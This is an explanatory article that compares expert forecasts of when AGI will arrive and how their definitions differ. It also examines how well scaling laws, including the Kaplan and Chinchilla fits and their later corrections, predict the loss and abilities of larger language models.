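# How well-founded are expert views on AGI timelines and scaling trends?

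## What do experts predict, and what do they mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines. Some timelines give a single year, but the more useful ones give probabilities for a range of dates, such as a 25% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Many forecasters support their dates with trends, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI systems and improvements in what those systems can do.

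### Forecasts as of late 2026

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. They give a 35 to 65% chance that a stronger milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress at about twice its historical rate.

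Anthropic's published date is just as early. In March 2025, the company told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this advice but is sceptical of the date.

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. About 1,800 to 1,900 people had made forecasts on each question.

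Researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences have given later dates. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed them since 2016, collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

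The Forecasting Research Institute polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers every month, and their forecasts are later still. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050. The panel's superforecasters, who scored high for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, say 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which both groups give a median probability of 80%.

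| Source | Milestone | What the milestone requires | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, quoting Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | A company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
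| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | One system that passes a fixed set of tests, easier than those in the next row | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | October 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | One system that passes a harder set, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | October 2026 |
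| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | Automation of all occupations | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (2039 to 2065), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

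### What the definitions require

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by which workers a company could do without. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. SAR applies the same test to research as a whole, so a company could reach it with a system that is mediocre at law or accountancy. The group cares about SAR because automated researchers might quickly build something much more general, but that is a separate prediction and not part of the definition.

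Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI, the group's milestone for general ability, in two ways: as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. These aren't quite equivalent, because much office work doesn't require a top expert. A system might automate that work and still perform worse than the best people in many fields.

HLMI is broader because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. AI Impacts has kept the question almost unchanged between survey rounds. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it asked respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

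The institute's post gives two definitions of AGI. The expert panel's forecasts use the one in the question put to panelists, which sets two conditions for a commercially available system. It must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of quality with no limit on cost.

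The institute asked panelists to estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and the year in which that will happen. An expert who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should therefore give a later year than the one in which he or she expects the system to exist.

Metaculus settles its AGI questions with tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the Metaculus question, uses the same criteria. A single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges may send text, images and audio and try hard to identify the machine. People can run such tests and see whether a system passes, but the result may not reflect how useful the system is. A system might do most office jobs well and still fail because nobody trained it to pass for human.

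Other groups define AGI differently. METR uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even complicated projects lasting several months. *A Definition of AGI*, by researchers from about thirty institutions, measures a system against human cognition, without reference to the labour market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

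### How much of the spread comes from different milestones?

Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people dating different milestones, and the clearest evidence is from sources that date two at once. Metaculus forecasters put a little over three years between weakly general AI and the first general system. A milestone that requires AI to be in actual use adds more time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers the gap between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does even half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and they attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to people dating different stages.

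The largest gap of this kind is harder to interpret. The AI Impacts respondents put HLMI at 2042 and the automation of all occupations at 2098, 56 years later. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not take over. Slow adoption does not explain the gap either. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires deployment as well as capability, but respondents were asked when occupations would become fully *automatable*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports this wording in its account of the previous round, when the gap was 69 years, from 2047 to 2116. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide. It probably reflects how the questions were worded more than the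 time between two stages of technology.

Definitions don't seem to explain most of the spread, because harder milestones often don't have later dates. TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, while the panel's AGI need only beat the 90th percentile on 90% of them. Yet the AI Futures forecasts put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, while the panel's median expert gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. The panel's AGI must also be on sale at a bounded cost, and a company might keep its best system to itself for a while. That could explain a few years' difference, but it can hardly explain a gap of more than a decade. HLMI includes physical work, yet its median date is also earlier than the panel's median for AGI.

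Forecasts also depend on when they were made. Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030 before METR's estimate came out and is now 2027 for the same milestone. The median for the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033 at the end of October 2025, and within a year it had moved more than two and a half years earlier. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared well-known forecasters' published timelines and found that most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, then moved later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The AI Impacts answers predate nearly all of these changes, and the expert panel replied six months before the METR estimate.

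Experts still disagree about how fast AI will progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two groups estimated the probability that AI progress over the next few years could fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the same METR estimate as the AI Futures authors and used their definition of SAR, but still put the probability of its arrival in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

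Differences between milestones therefore seem able to explain a few years of the spread in predictions, perhaps ten where a definition involves wide use. They don't explain why one group expects a milestone within about a year and another expects the same milestone around the middle of the century.

### How to read a probability forecast

Alexander, for example, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His forecast is skewed toward later dates, with seven years between the 25% point and the median and eleven between the median and the 75% point. Timelines usually have this shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but might take a very long time.

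Many readers of *AI 2027* have confused its most likely year (the mode) with the median, which can fall well after the mode in a lopsided distribution. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The condition attached to a forecast can also shift its date. The panel's median date of 2050 excludes the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Including that chance lowers the probability by 2050 to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The probability then reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they treat the medians of two separate answers as if one person had given both.

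Forecasters often call a range such as "2027 to 2045" a confidence interval. In statistics, the term has a narrower meaning that applies to measurements. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would produce intervals that include the true value 95% of the time. Nobody can repeat the arrival of AGI, so a range of dates for it only expresses how sure the forecaster is.

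Forecasters deserve to be that sure only if they are well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them happen. The usual measure of accuracy for a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

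Averaging Brier scores over many forecasts shows how much overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score. Someone who says 90% and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09. Someone who says 90% but is right only six times in ten averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Both averages require many forecasts with known outcomes.

### The vocabulary of training

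Many timelines are based on trends in how AI systems improve as developers train them. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some writers, including Sarma and colleagues, use the word more loosely to mean processing power and hardware in general.

Training a large language model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. Loss measures how badly it predicts. For each small piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that piece coming next. If the model gave it 50%, the loss is 0.69; if it gave 90%, the loss is 0.11. Developers try to reduce the average loss over a large body of text. In post-training, which follows, they fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement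 learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. This shapes what the model can do and how it behaves.

Loss measures how well a model predicts, which few people outside a laboratory care about for its own sake. To find out what a model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top models score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

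### Three claims inside a forecast

Anyone who forecasts AGI from a trend is claiming three things: that the trend exists, that it will continue, and that it will reach AGI by a certain date. Strong evidence for one claim may provide little support for the others, and it is easy to present a well-measured trend as if it established the date.

Alexander's case for 2034 contains all three. He starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He says this horizon has been growing exponentially. Anyone can check that claim against existing measurements and argue about how good those measurements are.

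There are no data yet to show whether the growth will continue. Alexander says it might not, because training data could become scarce at the top of the human range, or a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects. He also thinks AI might speed up its own development and exceed the trend, but he says the strength of that effect is one of the biggest unknowns in his model.

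His argument has the least support for the step from a long time horizon to 90% of knowledge-work jobs, as he acknowledges. He says current models are still confused, poor at acting on their own initiative and limited in situational awareness. He has no measured trend for these qualities, but they subjectively seem to him to be improving about as fast as the time horizon.

This last step is shorter when the AI Futures authors forecast SAR, because part of their evidence is a chart from Anthropic showing how much AI has automated the company's research and development, which is close to what SAR describes. Getting from SAR to TED-AI, a system that could replace lawyers and accountants, takes additional argument, so their claim about it is less well supported than the one about SAR.

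No AGI forecast has yet come true by an agreed standard, and both Metaculus questions remain open. Some researchers, however, think AGI already exists. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said so, as the Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but every respondent had the same definition of AGI: a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

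A date that passes without AGI counts against forecasters who were confident in it, but is weak evidence about those who hedged. If 2027 ends with no AGI, Alexander's 25% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.06 and a sceptic's 5% would get 0.003, but one comparison can't show which of them is better calibrated. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Evidence about accuracy therefore has to come indirectly, from how the same people and methods did on questions that have already resolved and from how well earlier trends held up when extended.

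## How well do scaling laws predict the loss of a larger model?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. Training a very large model costs so much that a developer can usually do it only once, so it helps to have a good estimate of the result beforehand. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and use the curve to predict the loss of a bigger one. If someone then trains the bigger model, researchers can compare its actual loss with the prediction, which is a more direct test than most other claims behind AGI timelines get.

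### How researchers make a scaling law

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model predicts one at a time. The researchers recorded the losses and fitted this formula to them:

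L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can always know the next word of a sentence. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. With the values Hoffmann and colleagues published, ten times as many parameters cuts the size term to 46% of its previous value, and ten times as many tokens cuts the data term to 52%. Each tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the loss never falls below E.

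Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. The combination with the lowest predicted loss is called compute-optimal.

### Bigger models or more data?

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had given developers different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth curves, some of which spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data.

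The law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the time, which had 137 to 530 billion parameters and were each trained on at most 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should instead grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for ten times the compute. This implied that DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, should have been about a quarter of the size and trained on about four times as much data. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task they measured. For Chinchilla's compute budget, Kaplan's formula gives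 an optimal size of about 800 billion parameters, which is more than ten times too large if Hoffmann and colleagues are right.

The test was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training) and a slightly different mix of data. The team also had only these two large runs to compare. But later studies support the result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its recommendations still held.

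Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws would eventually contradict each other. If data grew as slowly as they advised, the loss predicted from compute would fall below the minimum possible with that much data. They calculated that this would happen at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and said that this was still many orders of magnitude away. Gopher, a model from 2021, used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range.

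### Why the first law was wrong

Porian and colleagues traced the source of the difference. They analysed more than 900 training runs, using two datasets and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected its problems one by one. The table shows how the exponent changed. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow in the same proportion.

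| Training and analysis | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data | Exponent, RefinedWeb data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The value in the first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's raw estimate was 0.88. His team then adjusted that estimate for batch size, which is the amount of data a model processes between updates to its parameters.

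Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction. This makes little difference for a large model, but in the smallest ones it understated compute by about 90%. They had also used the same warm-up period for every model, during which the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters, gradually rises from a low value. The warm-up was so long that small models needed extra data to get past it. The fixed batch size was also too big for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

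All three problems were worst for the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the line, and the error grew as people extended it to larger models. Yet Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's law had an R² of at least 0.998, meaning that the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. A forecaster who judged the law by how well it fitted the data would have been very confident in it, even though the advice based on it was bad.

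Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the best balance between model size and data, but they seem to have been wrong about why Kaplan's team got a different result. They had suggested it was because Kaplan's team didn't match the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that this matters for the loss but hardly changes the best balance. Their runs were about as small as Kaplan's, though, and much smaller than Hoffmann's. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly finds that scaling laws hold for models of only a few million parameters if researchers tune them rigorously, but cautions against careless extrapolation.

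### The mistakes in Hoffmann's fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways. Two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the third, which used the formula above, implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from the position and colour of each point in a published chart, then refitted the formula to 240 of the runs.

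They found two faults. The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values because the original team had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with the other two methods.

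The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval is about fifty times wider. They calculate that an interval as narrow as the original would have required around 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. Even after the correction, the optimal ratio for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

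Scaling up Chinchilla shows how much the corrections matter. With ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and training tokens, each would grow by a factor of √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, published values | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E, the loss that never goes away | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
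| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| With 10 times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| With 1,000 times the compute | 1.78 | 1.86 |

At Chinchilla's scale, the two predictions are within 2% of each other. They differ more on the effect of extra compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 0.07 with the published values and by 0.05 with the corrected ones. Either change looks small. With the published values, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5%.

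At 1,000 times the compute, the published values predict a loss of 1.78, which is below 1.82, the lowest loss any model could reach on this kind of text under the corrected fit. Two fits that use the same formula and largely the same experiments can therefore match closely near the data but differ on what loss is possible with far more compute.

### How well have predictions of larger runs done?

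The most impressive published success is probably the prediction of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to the losses of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was simpler than Hoffmann's, with one term for compute and a constant for the loss that more compute can't remove. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

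A factor of 10,000 is a long way to extrapolate, but the smaller runs used to fit the curve covered an even wider range. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the smallest used around a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute. The runs therefore covered about six orders of magnitude, and the curve was extended across four more. OpenAI had also designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales, and it trained the small models in the same way as the large one. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which showed a chart but gave no figure for the error. A company is also more likely to publish a prediction that worked.

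Some newer tests are easier to check, such as Delphi, a set of 88 training runs by Held and the Marin Community that all use the same recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that 81 of the runs used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the other seven used up to 10²³, which is 333 times as much. The Delphi team's advance forecast of the loss for the seven larger runs missed by 0.018 on average. The ordinary Chinchilla formula, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, missed by 0.149, which is about twice the improvement from ten times the compute in the worked example. That comparison is rough because the losses were measured on different text.

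*Meta Models* reduced the average error to 0.009 by using a machine-learning system to correct the Chinchilla formula's predictions. The error was still larger at 10²³ FLOP (0.032) than at 10²¹ (0.005). This is weak evidence alone, because there was only one run at the largest size, but it fits the expected pattern. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about a curve's slope has a bigger effect further from the data, and that uncertainty about the lowest possible loss adds to it.

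Accuracy also depends on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to lower-compute runs, then tested them on 112 high-compute runs. For models near the best balance of size and data, Hoffmann's formula was off by 3.47% on average, while a formula that lets the effects of size and data interact was off by 0.88%. An error of 3.47% is nearly as large as the reduction in loss that Hoffmann's published values predict from ten times the compute.

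Scaling laws have also extrapolated well outside language. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) predicted the losses of five models that used up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit, with a largest error of 0.66%. The evidence suggests that careful researchers can predict loss to within a percent or two at a hundred times the compute or somewhat more, as long as they keep the recipe the same. The GPT-4 result suggests that this can work for a much larger increase in compute, but it is one case.

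### What happens when data runs short or changes?

Hoffmann's formula assumes that developers can always find more text. If model size and training data grow in the same proportion, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion.

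The formula also predicts the loss when a developer has more compute but no more data. If the data stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and the model grows without limit, the size term approaches zero but the data term doesn't change, so the loss can't fall below 1.85 with the published values. That is hardly better than the 1.86 that ten times the compute would achieve with enough new data.

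Developers can train on the same text more than once, but the formula counts a trillion repeated tokens as equal to a trillion fresh ones, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a correction that researchers have added, in which repeated tokens lose value exponentially. This correction can still overestimate the value of repeated tokens. With enough repetition a model starts to overfit, meaning that it learns the particular examples so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the correction doesn't account for overfitting, but that stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its data) prevents it.

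Loss can remain predictable even when data is scarce. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a formula that separates the number of examples a model is trained on from the number of different examples available. It matches Hoffmann's formula when data is plentiful and can also represent overfitting. In tests on published language-model data, it predicted runs with more compute and more unique data at least as accurately as any earlier formula. As data gets more expensive, the best strategy under Bryant's formula is to use a smaller collection of text and make more passes through it. A forecaster who expects data to run short should therefore expect extra compute to reduce loss by less than Hoffmann's formula implies, though it will probably still help.

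Developers also change the kind of data they use, and loss follows a different curve for each kind. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to 117 models trained on computer code and estimated E, the lowest possible loss, at 0.22, compared with about 1.7 to 1.8 for ordinary text. A different formula fitted the same runs slightly better and put the lowest possible loss at zero. The experiments couldn't settle whether that minimum is above zero, and forecasts for a vastly larger model would depend on it.

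A new data mixture might only move the whole loss curve up or down, in which case small experiments would still show how quickly loss improves with scale. But the best mixture might also depend on the size of the model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes formulas of both kinds. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) notes that the more flexible kind always fits the existing runs at least as well, because it includes the simpler one as a special case. A better fit to those runs therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

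### What can a forecaster conclude from a scaling law?

A scaling law is good evidence about the loss of a larger model if the developer keeps the recipe fixed, has enough suitable data and doesn't extrapolate too far beyond the models used to fit the law. Outsiders often can't check these conditions. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, training compute or data, so nobody outside the company could have repeated its prediction.

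Knowing the compute budget wouldn't be enough either, because developers often choose not to minimise loss. A smaller model costs less to run, so it can be worth training one for much longer than the formula recommends. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. That is more than ninety times Chinchilla's ratio.

The formula also has no variable for time. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training a compute-optimal model with ten trillion parameters would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens, but their law doesn't predict when a company will be willing to pay for that much compute or whether that much good text will exist. To get a date from the law, a forecaster also has to predict spending, chip production and the supply of data.

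Even if forecasters knew the date of the training run, they would know only when a model would reach a given loss, not what the model could do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. Porian and colleagues list the focus on pre-training loss as a limitation of all this work, including their own. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 might make a model much more useful or barely change it, and post-training can further alter its abilities.

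## Can a model's abilities be predicted from its compute or loss?

Predicting what a planned model will be able to do takes two steps. The first is to predict its loss from its compute, which scaling laws do well as long as the training recipe stays the same. The second is to predict from that loss how well the model will perform tasks, such as answering exam questions or fixing software, and this step is much less reliable.

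Some evidence suggests that the second step should work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviews earlier studies which found that models with the same loss tend to do equally well on tasks, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result in which this held even across different architectures, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same. But developers often change the data, and then two models with the same loss may have different abilities.

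Loss is also an average over many kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any particular task. A slightly lower loss could come from better arithmetic or from better guesses about punctuation. Predicting the finished model's abilities also requires accounting for post-training.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. They concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models alone. Typically, models do no better than chance on a task until they reach a certain size, then do much better. If important abilities usually emerge this way, forecasters might see no sign of one until someone trains a model that has it.

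In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that how researchers score the tests might cause these jumps. The jumps appear with all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer exactly matches the correct one. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the probability a model gives to the correct tokens rises smoothly.

A model can improve steadily while its test scores stay almost flat and then rise sharply. Suppose each answer on a test is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right independently, and only a perfect answer earns credit. A model that gets 50% of tokens right will produce a perfect answer about 0.1% of the time. That rises to about 3% when token accuracy is 70%, 11% when it is 80%, and 35% when it is 90%.

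Both sides can be right about a test like this. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number gets little from nine correct digits, so the useful ability does appear late. A smoother measure shows progress earlier, but forecasters still have to work out how accurate the model must be on each token before it becomes useful.

Better metrics don't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent" whatever the metric, and *Small-Scale Experiments* also concludes that choosing a metric carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

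### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though a model only has to choose from a short list. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They ran five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute.

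On ARC Challenge, a question-answering benchmark, the log of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the probabilities were rescaled so that only the listed answers counted, and it fell further when each answer was marked right or wrong.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a 40% probability. If it divides the other 60% evenly, each wrong answer gets 20% and the model chooses correctly. If it puts all 60% on one wrong answer, it chooses that answer instead. Extra compute usually raises the probability of the correct answer, but it usually raises the probabilities of the wrong ones too, by amounts that vary enormously.

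These effects don't cancel out over many questions. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with Brier scores, which change smoothly, didn't help much either, so a smoother metric isn't always enough. But the largest models in the study had only about 13 billion parameters, and it didn't cover tasks such as writing software.

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

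They also found that small choices could change the result. When they measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the training dataset that had looked better for one task looked worse. Two research groups had tested ten tasks in common, and three showed different trends in the two studies. On a test of common sense, performance improved steadily in one study but went up and down in the other, which had used fewer answer choices, among other differences.

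The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks, so it is not the chance that a forecast will succeed. Some of the irregularity may have simple causes. One of the two studies found no trend on a yes-or-no reading test, but only because its models covered a narrow range of losses. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually make these predictions more reliable. For now, a forecaster needs to check that a task scales predictably before relying on its trend.

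### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can be a big improvement

Even when an ability improves steadily, percentage scores can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial next to a rise from 10% to 20%, but the two are about the same size on a log-odds scale. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

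log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in score | Percentage points gained | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

The log-odds scale is useful because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. If the curve is logistic, as is usually assumed, steady progress adds the same amount to the log-odds each year. A model series that starts at 2% and gains 0.8 in log-odds a year would score about 4%, 9%, 18%, 33%, 53% and 71% over the next six years. A straight line from the starting score through the second-year score would predict only about 24% in the sixth year.

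Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, made this kind of mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he says his forecasts were too slow partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%.

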